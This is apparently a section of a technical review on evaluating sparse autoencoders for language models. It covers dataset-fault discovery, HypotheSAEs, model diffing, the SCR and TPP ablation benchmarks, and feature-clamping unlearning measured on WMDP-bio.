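Kantamneni and colleagues found two faulty datasets among the 113 they collected for their classification tests. One was CoLA, a well-known set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature from the million-feature autoencoder appeared to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. The researchers read the sentences that the feature fired on but CoLA labels as grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical.

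To check, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from the CoLA label on 25% of them. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13% of labels, so some of the 25% may be the language models' mistakes. The labels are suspect, but it is uncertain how many are wrong.

They then compared three classifiers trained on the original labels, using the panel's votes as the correct answers. All three had about the same overall accuracy. On the sentences where the panel contradicted CoLA, the single feature did best, a probe on 128 features came second, and logistic regression on the activations did clearly worse. The test favours weak classifiers, so this result doesn't establish that the feature is robust to bad labels. On these sentences, the correct answer is always the opposite of the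 label, so a classifier that had learned the labels perfectly would score 0%, while random guessing would score 50%. If the feature had the same overall accuracy as the other classifiers but did better on these sentences, it must have done worse on the rest.

The other dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT, and the task is to tell them apart. One feature separated them with an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Since their probes read only the last token, a probe could score well on this dataset without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

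Ordinary logistic regression also exposed both faults. For CoLA, reading the sentences where the classifier's prediction differed from the label was enough. For the AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of general text, and found that it scored punctuation highest.

Features still have some practical advantages. A dense probe gives one score per token, so if a dataset has several faults, the probe's top-scoring examples may mix them or show only the largest. Different features can pick out different faults. Many features also already have descriptions and examples on Neuronpedia, whereas a new probe has to be run over a large corpus to find examples. Smith and colleagues used autoencoder features to clean their harmful-intent data and quickly found formatting cues such as closing brackets. They think they could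 have found these without an autoencoder, given more time. Neither team measured the time saved.

### HypotheSAEs

The most developed discovery method is HypotheSAEs, from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It takes texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their clicks, and proposes concepts that predict the outcome. Movva and colleagues train a small autoencoder, with about a thousand features, on embeddings of the dataset's texts. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole text, so they don't need to pool tokens.

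To select features, they fit a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the outcomes of the $N$ texts, $Z$ contains the feature activations and $\beta$ contains the weights. The method adjusts $\lambda$ until the desired number of features remains, usually 20. GPT-4o then reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the method keeps the description that best predicts the feature's activations on 200 texts.

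The description has to be accurate because the hypothesis is about the concept it names, not about the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much predictive power the description can lose. Let the separation $S$ be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the concept (or on which the feature does and does not fire), ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

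$$S_{\text{concept}} \ \ge\ S_{\text{feature}} - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(p,\ q)}$$

where precision and recall measure how well the concept matches the feature's firing, $p$ is the share of texts without the concept, and $q$ the share on which the feature does not fire. Suppose $S_{\text{feature}} = 0.20$ and $p = q = 0.95$. If precision and recall are both 0.95, the concept's separation is at least 0.15. If they are both 0.84, the guarantee falls to 0.03. The descriptions in the experiments had an average F1 of 0.84, so the bound alone promises little, and the hypotheses still have to be tested on new texts.

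Movva and colleagues ran that test on three datasets: pairs of headlines for the same article, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches by Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. GPT-4o mini labelled held-out texts for each of the 20 concepts, and a regression on all 20 sets of labels showed which concepts contributed. A concept counted as confirmed if its p-value was below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20).

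*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* compares the method with three published alternatives and with three versions of it that don't use an autoencoder. The last column averages the predictive scores on the three datasets (AUC for headlines and speeches, explained variance for reviews).

| Method | Source of the concepts | Confirmed, out of 60 | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Autoencoder features | 45 | 0.72 |
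| No autoencoder | Single dimensions of the embedding | 30 | 0.71 |
| No autoencoder | 20 neurons of a network trained on the outcome | 27 | 0.70 |
| No autoencoder | Principal components of the embedding | 23 | 0.70 |
| NLParam | Neurons of a trained network, with repeated refinement by a language model | 24 | 0.63 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 23 | 0.63 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model reading labelled examples | 20 | 0.70 |

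The versions without an autoencoder are the fairest comparison because they share the other steps. They predicted the outcome almost as well but yielded far fewer separate concepts. Their descriptions also fitted less well, with an average F1 of at most 0.64. The autoencoder therefore helped mainly by dividing the information into distinct parts that a language model could describe.

Many of the confirmed concepts are informative. For example, headlines did better if they mentioned surprise or embarrassing situations, and worse if they included a question for the reader. Other confirmed concepts are uninformative, such as the hypothesis that speeches criticising Republican leadership come from Democrats. Another linked the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" to Republicans, probably because they controlled the Senate at the time and handled its routine business.

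### Comparing two language models

Researchers also use discovery methods to audit language models by looking for differences between two models' answers to the same prompts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and compare how often each feature in that model's autoencoder fires. The method therefore works even for models whose activations are not public, but it describes only their text. In one comparison, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models.

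Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with features than with a language model that read the answers directly, and the language model cost two to eight times as much. But in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) removed much of this advantage with a better baseline. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. They discarded groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model. They also improved the autoencoder method by letting the reading model see the prompts as well as the answers. Both methods used 1,000 real user prompts, and a language-model judge tested the hypotheses on 500 others.

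| Models compared | Language model only | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B and a version trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, false facts, much shorter answers | Harmful advice, aggressive financial strategies |
| Gemma-2-9B and a version trained to assume that the user is female | Lower-quality answers, false facts | Lower-quality answers, odd end-of-text patterns |
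| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables "to present organized and structured information" | More pipe and hyphen characters, more mathematical notation |

The two methods were about equally accurate, and three language models rated their hypotheses as similarly interesting. The autoencoder method produced more literal hypotheses. For example, both methods detected the tables in the newer Gemini release's answers, but the autoencoder method's hypotheses described them by the characters used to draw them. Only the language-model method detected that the Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder method may have missed this because it records only whether a feature fires anywhere in an answer, which is a poor measure of length.

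Neither method found the assumption about the user's gender, because it rarely showed in the answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a method with access to the model's activations might have found it. Their study also did not compare costs, so the savings reported by Jiang and colleagues may still hold. Those savings are largest when a study compares many models, because each answer needs to pass through the autoencoder only once.

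### Scoring discovery

The simplest score is the number of hypotheses that new data confirm. It depends on how many a method proposes: HypotheSAEs had 15 of 20 confirmed on the speeches, but 33 of 100 in a longer run. Methods should therefore propose the same number. For comparisons between models, Kempf and colleagues recommend two separate measures. Frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour more in one answer than in the other, and accuracy $a$ is the share of those on which it is the predicted model's answer. The measure closest to that of Jiang and colleagues combines them:

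$$\text{verified difference} = f\,(2a - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model gets the same score, 0.10, as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare dangerous behaviour would want the first. In the Qwen comparison, the harmful-advice hypothesis was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%.

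Counting confirmed hypotheses doesn't show what a method missed, so testers need data with known answers. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Searching for pairs of features that fire together recovered the combinations, whereas a language model found them only for some orderings of the texts. In a similar test of HypotheSAEs, the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to one of five topics. The method recovered two topics exactly and three in a form that was too broad or too narrow.

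Held-out predictive power measures how much of the outcome the concepts explain together. It is more informative when the regression also includes predictors that researchers already knew about. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues started from 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. These phrases alone gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 confirmed hypotheses raised it to 0.74. For the headlines, adding the new hypotheses to five from an earlier study raised AUC from 0.59 to 0.70. However, obvious hypotheses can also predict well. HypoGeniC beat HypotheSAEs on restaurant reviews partly because of hypotheses such as disappointment with the meal, which nearly restate the star rating.

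Human time is the hardest to measure. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with 905 minutes and $70 for NLParam and 3 minutes and $0.19 for BERTopic, but these figures cover only computation. Human ratings give a better indication of the time people spend. Three researchers rated the confirmed hypotheses for headlines and speeches. Of HypotheSAEs' 40 candidates, 23 were confirmed and rated both helpful and easy to interpret. BERTopic came second with 7 of 40. Someone reading every candidate would go through about two per useful idea with HypotheSAEs and about six with BERTopic. To measure human time directly, researchers could give analysts datasets with planted faults, randomly assign the analysts to work with or without features, and record how long they take to find each fault.

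## Ablating features and reading the effect with probes

Researchers can detect a concept by just reading a feature's activation, but they have to change that activation to remove the concept. Doing so tests two more properties of the autoencoder. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues ask whether a small group of features captures everything the model's activations contain about the concept (completeness) and whether other concepts have their own features (isolation). If both hold, ablating the gender features should make a gender classifier fail without affecting a profession classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), both derived from the SHIFT procedure, score autoencoders on this basis.

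### Ways to change a feature

Let $L$ be the set of chosen features, $z_j$ the original activation of feature $j$ and $z'_j$ its new value. The edited activation is

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in L} (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j$$

The interventions differ in the new value:

| Intervention | New value $z'_j$ | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Those on which the feature fires |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average over a dataset | Nearly all |
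| Clamping | A fixed negative number | Those on which the feature fires |
| Swapping | The feature's value on another input | Those the researcher chooses |

For example, a word in a French recipe might have $x = (1.9,\ 3.0,\ 0.7)$, where the French feature has direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and activation 3. Zero ablation subtracts three times the direction, which gives $(0.1,\ 0.6,\ 0.7)$. Clamping the feature to −2 subtracts five times the direction and gives $(-1.1,\ -1.0,\ 0.7)$. Replacing the activation with its value on another text, say 1, subtracts twice the direction and gives $(0.7,\ 1.4,\ 0.7)$.

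SAEBench clamps features to values from −25 to −200 in its unlearning test. For RAVEL, it swaps feature values instead, copying them from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan. Mean ablation is common for neurons, which have no natural "off" value. A sparse feature is already zero on most tokens, and Guo and colleagues note that mean ablation also shifts the activation where the feature does not fire. SCR and TPP use zero ablation.

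### Why the error term goes back in

In practice, the researcher encodes $x$, changes the chosen features, decodes the result, and then adds the error term $x - \hat{x}$:

$$x' = \underbrace{\hat{x} + \sum_{j \in L} (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j}_{\text{edited reconstruction}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x})}_{\text{error term}}$$

The two copies of $\hat{x}$ cancel, leaving the formula above. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that the intervention then changes only the targeted features.

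Without the error term, zero ablation in the recipe example would give $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ instead of $(0.1,\ 0.6,\ 0.7)$. The difference is small here but can be large in a real model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports errors of 1–15% of the variance for its autoencoders. An error with 10% of the variance is about a third as long as a typical activation (measured from the mean), because length grows with the square root of variance. Leaving it out could therefore change the activation more than ablating a feature does. If a probe then did worse, the researcher could not tell whether the ablation or the missing error caused the drop. In the paper's test on English grammar, removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model.

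When the error is added back, whatever the autoencoder failed to capture about a concept survives every ablation. This lowers the score, as it should in a test of completeness. Karvonen and colleagues leave the error term out for RAVEL, where adding it often lowered the score by about 0.02, possibly because the error term for "Paris" still carries information about Paris, which counteracts the swapped features.

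### Why zero ablation is the stricter test

Suppose four features represent gender, and each adds 1 to a probe's score on a woman's biography. A researcher who finds only one of them and sets it to zero lowers the total from 4 to 3, so the probe still detects gender. Clamping the same feature so that it contributes −3 lowers the total to 0, which makes the edit look complete even though the researcher missed the other three features.

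Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation because zeroing features removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the features that represent it. Strongly changing a few important features, by contrast, can alter a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. But a successful ablation does not prove that the set is complete, because the probe may ignore some of the remaining features.

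### SHIFT: removing gender by hand

Marks and colleagues wanted to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier without any labels that separate it from the intended one. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit the labels perfectly using either profession or gender. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M and then applied SHIFT:

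1. Estimate how much zero-ablating each feature would change the classifier's loss, and keep the features with a large effect. This left 67 features from autoencoders at several places in the model.
2. Inspect each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated.
3. Zero-ablate the features that seem irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.
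4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

Measuring every effect in step 1 directly would require a separate run for each feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. A single gradient at the original activation gave accurate estimates for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the original activation and zero.

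The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, using the training data's pairing of gender and profession, so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
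|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, a rival method that restricts the classifier to named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| After ablating 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
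| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These figures also reveal what the ablation cost. Half of the test biographies fit the pattern in the training data, and the other half (female professors and male nurses) reverse it. On a reversed biography, the classifier's answer matches either the profession or the gender, but never both. If $a$ is the accuracy on the biographies that fit the pattern and $r$ the profession accuracy on the reversed ones, then

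$$\text{profession} = \frac{a + r}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{a + (1 - r)}{2}$$

Solving for the original classifier gives $a = 0.993$ and $r = 0.245$. After SHIFT, $a = 0.925$ and $r = 0.845$. The ablation therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on biographies that fit the pattern and raised it by 60 on those that reverse it.

The further training used the biased data, in which gender is as good a cue as profession, so a classifier with easy access to gender could have learned to use it again. But gender accuracy stayed near 50%, which suggests that little usable information about gender remained.

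SHIFT was impractical with neurons because essentially none were interpretable enough to judge. Even choosing neurons with the help of gender labels worked less well than choosing features by hand.

SHIFT is meant to work even when its users don't know the unwanted cue in advance, but this experiment tests that only partly. The researchers who judged the features had designed the dataset, so they knew that gender was the cue.

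Karvonen and colleagues later repeated the task with ablations at different places in the model:

| Place of the ablation | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4, with 16 ReLU autoencoders | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Residual stream at layer 4, with one TopK autoencoder | 90% |

The embedding is each token's vector before the first layer, when the model has not yet used any context. Ablating features there was almost as good as ablating them at all 16 places. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from single words such as "she", and deleting gendered words from the biographies would be a useful baseline. The last row shows that one newer autoencoder could replace 16 older ones, which makes the test much simpler to run.

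### Spurious correlation removal

SCR automates SHIFT so that it can score an autoencoder. For professors and nurses, the procedure is as follows:

1. Build a biased training set of male professors and female nurses, and a balanced test set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear probe for profession on the biased set. It will typically use both profession and gender.
3. Train a second probe to predict gender, and rank the autoencoder's features by the absolute value of their attribution to it.
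4. Zero-ablate the top $k$ features in the activations of the test biographies and add the error term back.
5. Apply the biased probe to the edited activations, without retraining it, and measure its profession accuracy.

The score compares the gain in accuracy with the largest gain one could expect:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

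$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. The ablation gained 0.20 out of a possible 0.35, so the score is 0.57. A score of 0 means no improvement, a score of 1 means the biased probe now matches the oracle's accuracy, and a negative score means the ablation made the probe less accurate. The original SHIFT experiment would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$.

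Step 3 uses gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to avoid. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version closer to SHIFT, which ranks features by their attribution to the biased probe and has a language model discard those related to profession. The version with gender labels is faster and gave similar results. It measures whether the autoencoder has separate features for gender, but not whether a person could have spotted the problem without labels.

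The test requires a probe that uses both cues. If the biased probe is 95% accurate on gender and 50% accurate on profession, it has learned almost nothing about profession, so removing gender cannot help it. The equations for $a$ and $r$ also show that the average of the two accuracies cannot exceed 75%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore picked pairs of classes on which the biased probe reached at least 60% accuracy for both cues.

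How a probe divides its reliance between the cues depends on the language model and on the training settings. With large training batches on Gemma-2-2B, the probe's gender accuracy was below 55%, and smaller batches produced a more even mixture. The table gives the accuracies in the 2024 paper before ablation and after the best ablation with any autoencoder:

| Model | Pair | Gender, before → after | Profession, before → after |
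|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor / nurse | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect / journalist | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor / nurse | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect / journalist | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.55 |

The probe for Gemma-2-2B relied more on profession than on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues ablated profession features to improve its accuracy on gender. This still tests whether the autoencoder separates the two concepts, but it is the reverse of removing gender bias.

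Dividing by $A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}$ makes different pairs comparable but can magnify noise. An error of 0.01 in the ablated accuracy changes the score by 0.03 when the possible gain is 0.35, but by 0.20 when the possible gain is only 0.05. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions with gender as the unwanted cue, and four pairs of product categories with review sentiment as the unwanted cue.

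### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR requires texts with two sets of labels that researchers can correlate artificially, while TPP works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions, such as accountant and dentist, and five product categories.

For each class $j$, the researcher trains a probe that distinguishes it from the other classes, with accuracy $A_j$. Next, they select the features with the highest positive attribution to class $i$, zero-ablate them, and measure the accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of every probe. The accuracy drop is $D_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}$, and the score is

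$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\; D_{i,i} \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\; D_{i,j}$$

With three classes and invented drops, the calculation looks like this:

| Ablated features | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | **0.25** | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Architect | 0.03 | **0.20** | 0.05 |
| Dentist | 0.01 | 0.03 | **0.30** |

The target probes, in bold, lose 0.25 on average, and the others lose 0.03, so the score is 0.22. The score subtracts the second number because destroying the whole activation would also ruin the target probe. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, used a deletion test on image models to measure how much accuracy fell for the target class. A large fall shows that the features matter to the target class, but they could matter just as much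 to other classes.

Unlike SCR, TPP is not divided by the largest possible gain, so even a perfect ablation would score well below 1. If half of a probe's test texts belong to its class, a probe that can no longer recognise the class still has an accuracy of about 0.5. A probe that starts at 0.95 can therefore lose only about 0.45.

The published formulas for TPP are inconsistent with the published results. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues compute $A_{i,j} - A_j$ for every pair, then take the largest value among the target probes minus the largest among the others. SAEBench uses means instead of maxima. Both versions subtract the original accuracy from the ablated one, so drops in accuracy are negative. For the table above, the version with means gives $-0.25 - (-0.03) = -0.22$, and the version with maxima gives $-0.20 - (-0.01) = -0.19$. A good autoencoder would therefore get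 a negative score, even though higher scores are meant to be better in both papers.

SAEBench's output files record drops in accuracy as positive numbers. In one file on Hugging Face, for a Matryoshka autoencoder on layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating two features lowers the target probes' accuracy by 0.109 and the other probes' by 0.016. The file lists the difference, 0.093, as the total. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which runs TPP on a newer Gemma model, also defines the score by drops in accuracy.

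Similar totals can also come from different drops. In a second file on Hugging Face, for an autoencoder on layer 12, the total with two features is again 0.093, but the target probes lose 0.141 and the others 0.048. With five features, the target probes lose about the same in both files (0.212 and 0.202), but the totals are 0.167 and 0.107 because the other probes lose about twice as much in the layer-12 file. Both drops are therefore worth reporting alongside the total.

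### Training progress, sparsity and design

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SCR and TPP measure anything useful by checking whether the scores improve as an autoencoder trains and whether they peak at a particular sparsity. They trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders on 200 million tokens and also tested JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope. In the main experiments, on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, they ablated up to 50 features that had passed the language-model judge.

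Both scores rose with training on average. SCR reached 85% of its final value in the first 10% of training (20 million tokens). For TPP, the TopK autoencoders reached 80% of their final score by the same point, while the ReLU autoencoders took until 31% of training.

TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders did better than ReLU autoencoders on both scores. The two newer designs had their highest SCR at an L0 between 20 and 100, but the best sparsity for TPP was very different, even though the tests are closely related. Karvonen and colleagues did not explain this difference and advised using both scores only as part of a broader set of tests.

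Later evidence on training is less favourable. Chanin followed four autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B through 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 features ablated, both scores declined as training went on. With 10 features, SCR declined for two of the four. Both results could be correct, since the two studies differ in layer and in the use of a judge, and most of the rise that Karvonen and colleagues saw came in the first 20 million tokens. If so, the scores would distinguish a trained autoencoder from a barely trained one but would be a poor guide to later improvements. Chanin recommends against using either score to evaluate autoencoders.

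### The number of ablated features

Ablating too few features leaves most of the concept in place, and all autoencoders score near zero. If too many are ablated, even an autoencoder that spreads a concept over hundreds of features can remove it. The 2024 paper raises the number until the autoencoders' scores differ, but a number chosen this way has no meaning for a user.

SAEBench's budget of 20 features is small enough for a person to inspect by hand. Karvonen and colleagues found that the relative results of different designs were consistent from 5 to 50 features but not at 500, which they consider too many for human analysis.

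A comparison in *The Signs Were Always There* supports using a small budget. The paper tests a method that needs no training and represents concepts by groups of the activation's raw dimensions. Removing a concept this way took several groups. With enough groups, the removal was as selective as with autoencoder features, and at the largest budget it was more selective. An autoencoder's advantage on TPP is therefore that it concentrates a concept in few features, and a large budget hides this advantage.

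### Erasing a concept from the activations

SCR and TPP apply the original probes to the edited activations. If a probe fails, the ablation has removed the information that this probe used, but a newly trained probe might still detect the concept elsewhere in the activation. SCR omits SHIFT's optional training step, which partly tests for this.

Dedicated erasure methods are designed to prevent any linear probe from detecting a concept. The best known is LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023). No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if the average activation is the same for texts with and without the concept, so LEACE computes the smallest change to the activations that makes these averages equal on the data used to fit it. Zeroing 20 features may bring the averages closer but would make them equal only by coincidence.

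LEACE should therefore be better at erasing concepts, though Karvonen and colleagues did not compare it with their ablations. Their stated goal was to measure progress in autoencoders, not to improve on existing erasure methods. A high SCR score alone is thus no reason to use an autoencoder when labels for the unwanted concept are available. SHIFT has a clearer advantage when such labels are unavailable, because LEACE requires them.

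### Effects on a probe and effects on the model

In SCR and TPP, the edited activation goes directly to the probe without passing through the language model's later layers. This makes the tests fast. With stored activations, SAEBench takes about six minutes per autoencoder for SCR and two for TPP. But the scores don't measure whether the ablation would change the text the model generates.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a task with true and false statements in which one set of features ranked highly both for a probe and for the model's own answer, and another set ranked highly only for the probe. Ablating the first set changed many of the model's answers from "true" to "false". Ablating the second set left the output unchanged in all three examples shown. The features that a probe relies on most can therefore be irrelevant to the model's answer.

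The same work found that ablating features can change a probe's predictions a lot on the autoencoder's reconstructions but very little on the raw activations. Most of what the probe used in the raw activations lay outside the ablated features. A test that leaves out the error term could therefore make an ablation look much more complete than it is.

A probe can also miss features that affect the model. Guo and colleagues examined 548 ablations that clearly affected the model's answer, according to gradients. In 213 of them, the probe registered no change because the feature never fired on the last token. Even when the probe predicted the direction of the effect correctly, it typically overstated its size by a factor of 7.5 to 11.

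Gao and colleagues proposed a score that uses neither a probe nor labels. Ablation sparsity measures how widely the effect of ablating a single feature spreads across the model's output. If $v_i$ is the change in the model's raw score for output token $i$, the effective number of affected tokens is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

If an ablation changes the score of one token by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the result is 16/16 = 1. If it changes the scores of four tokens by 1 each, the result is 16/4 = 4. A low number means that the feature has a narrow effect, as expected of a feature for one specific concept. But the affected tokens may be unrelated to the texts on which the feature fires, and a feature for a broad property such as French should affect many tokens. The measure therefore describes how a feature affects the model, but not whether the feature matches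 a concept.

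## Ablating and editing features to change what the model does

An ablation can ruin a probe without changing the model's answers, because the later layers may not use the direction that the probe reads, or may have a second copy of the information. In a test on the first letters of words, Karvonen and colleagues note that ablating features at a word's own token has no effect in the later layers, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the last token of the prompt. An ablation can also have a real effect that is too small to change the answer, such as lowering the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.80.

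Tests of behaviour run the edited activation through the rest of the model and score the output. They also reveal unintended damage to other abilities. However, they take longer than SCR and TPP. In SAEBench, the fact-editing test RAVEL takes 45 minutes per autoencoder and the unlearning test takes 10. They also require a capable model, since researchers cannot test whether knowledge was removed if the model never had it.

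### Unlearning a subject

Unlearning means removing knowledge or an ability from a trained model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to do this with features in two small Gemma models trained to follow instructions. Their subject was hazardous biology, which they tested with the 1,273 multiple-choice questions of a benchmark called WMDP-bio. The procedure has four steps:

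1. Find the questions that the model really knows. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so Farrell and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. The older model, Gemma 2B, answered 44% of the questions correctly, but only 13.5% passed this stricter test.
2. Choose features that fire often on text about the subject and rarely on ordinary text.
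3. Whenever one of these features fires, clamp it to a fixed negative number.
4. Ask the questions again. Then ask unrelated questions on history, geography, computer science and ageing, taken from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and measure how much worse the model has become at predicting ordinary web text.

In a case study, they clamped a single feature that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. When they set it to zero, the model still gave the right answer to a question on that topic a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall at clamp values between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model chose a wrong option with a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest activation on the benchmark was 10.88, so a clamp at −20 moves that activation nearly three times as far as setting it to zero does. Accuracy on the unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp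 went below −30.

It is less clear what the model had lost. With the clamp in place, it answered this question wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders. A model that had forgotten the answer and guessed each time would be wrong in about 18, so this case looks like forgetting. But for other features and questions, the number of wrong orders ranged from 2 to 24. A model that guessed independently each time would be wrong in all 24 orders for only about one question in a thousand, so a model that fails in every order has probably replaced the old answer with another one. Farrell and colleagues describe forgetting and replacement as quite different outcomes and do not say which is preferable.

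### How SAEBench scores unlearning

The result depends on the number of features, on how strictly the selection excludes features that fire on ordinary text, and on the size of the clamp. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of these settings for each autoencoder. It discards every combination that lowers accuracy on the unrelated questions to 0.99 or less, and keeps the lowest accuracy on the hazardous questions among the rest. Both accuracies cover only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order, so they start at 1. With invented results for four settings, the rule works like this:

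| Features | Clamp | Unrelated accuracy | Target accuracy | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −25 | 1.000 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 10 | −100 | 0.993 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 20 | −100 | 0.983 | 0.40 | No |
| 20 | −200 | 0.930 | 0.15 | No |

The result for this autoencoder is 0.62. Without the limit, the rule would pick the last row, whose clamp also damages the model's knowledge of other subjects. The limit is strict, allowing a setting to cause only two mistakes on the 300 unrelated questions that Farrell and colleagues had for the newer model, Gemma-2-2B. The rule picks the best of 16 settings using the same questions on which the result is reported, so some of the apparent unlearning may be luck.

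A more serious gap is that the unrelated subjects don't include ordinary biology. Natural selection is taught in school, and a clamp that made the model useless for biology homework could still receive a perfect score. Farrell and colleagues claim minimal side effects for single features only in domains other than biology.

The scores also vary greatly by layer. Karvonen and colleagues found almost no unlearning at any width on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, while earlier layers did better. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) reports that middle layers worked best for making an image generator forget what a particular person looks like. A poor unlearning score may therefore be due more to the layer than to the autoencoder.

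### Features against fine-tuning

Farrell and colleagues compared clamping 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B with a baseline called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights of three layers. RMU trains the model to change the direction and size of its activations on hazardous text and to keep its activations on Wikipedia text unchanged.

Clamping and RMU could both lower accuracy on the hazardous questions to similar levels. At those levels, clamping reduced accuracy on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but it seemed to harm the prediction of web text less. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the side effects of clamping are similar to RMU's or larger, and that either the autoencoders or the intervention would have to improve a great deal. After RMU, the older Gemma model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%, so at least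 part of RMU's effect was to make the model favor that answer.

Clamping might also work because, once the encoder recognises the subject, a large push in any direction confuses the model enough to spoil its answer. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the chosen features as detectors but clamped a random feature whenever one of them fired. On Gemma-2-2B, this caused much less unlearning and harmed text prediction more, so the features' own directions mattered. On the older model, random directions worked just as well, so the result there is evidence that the features detect biology, but not that their directions encode the knowledge.

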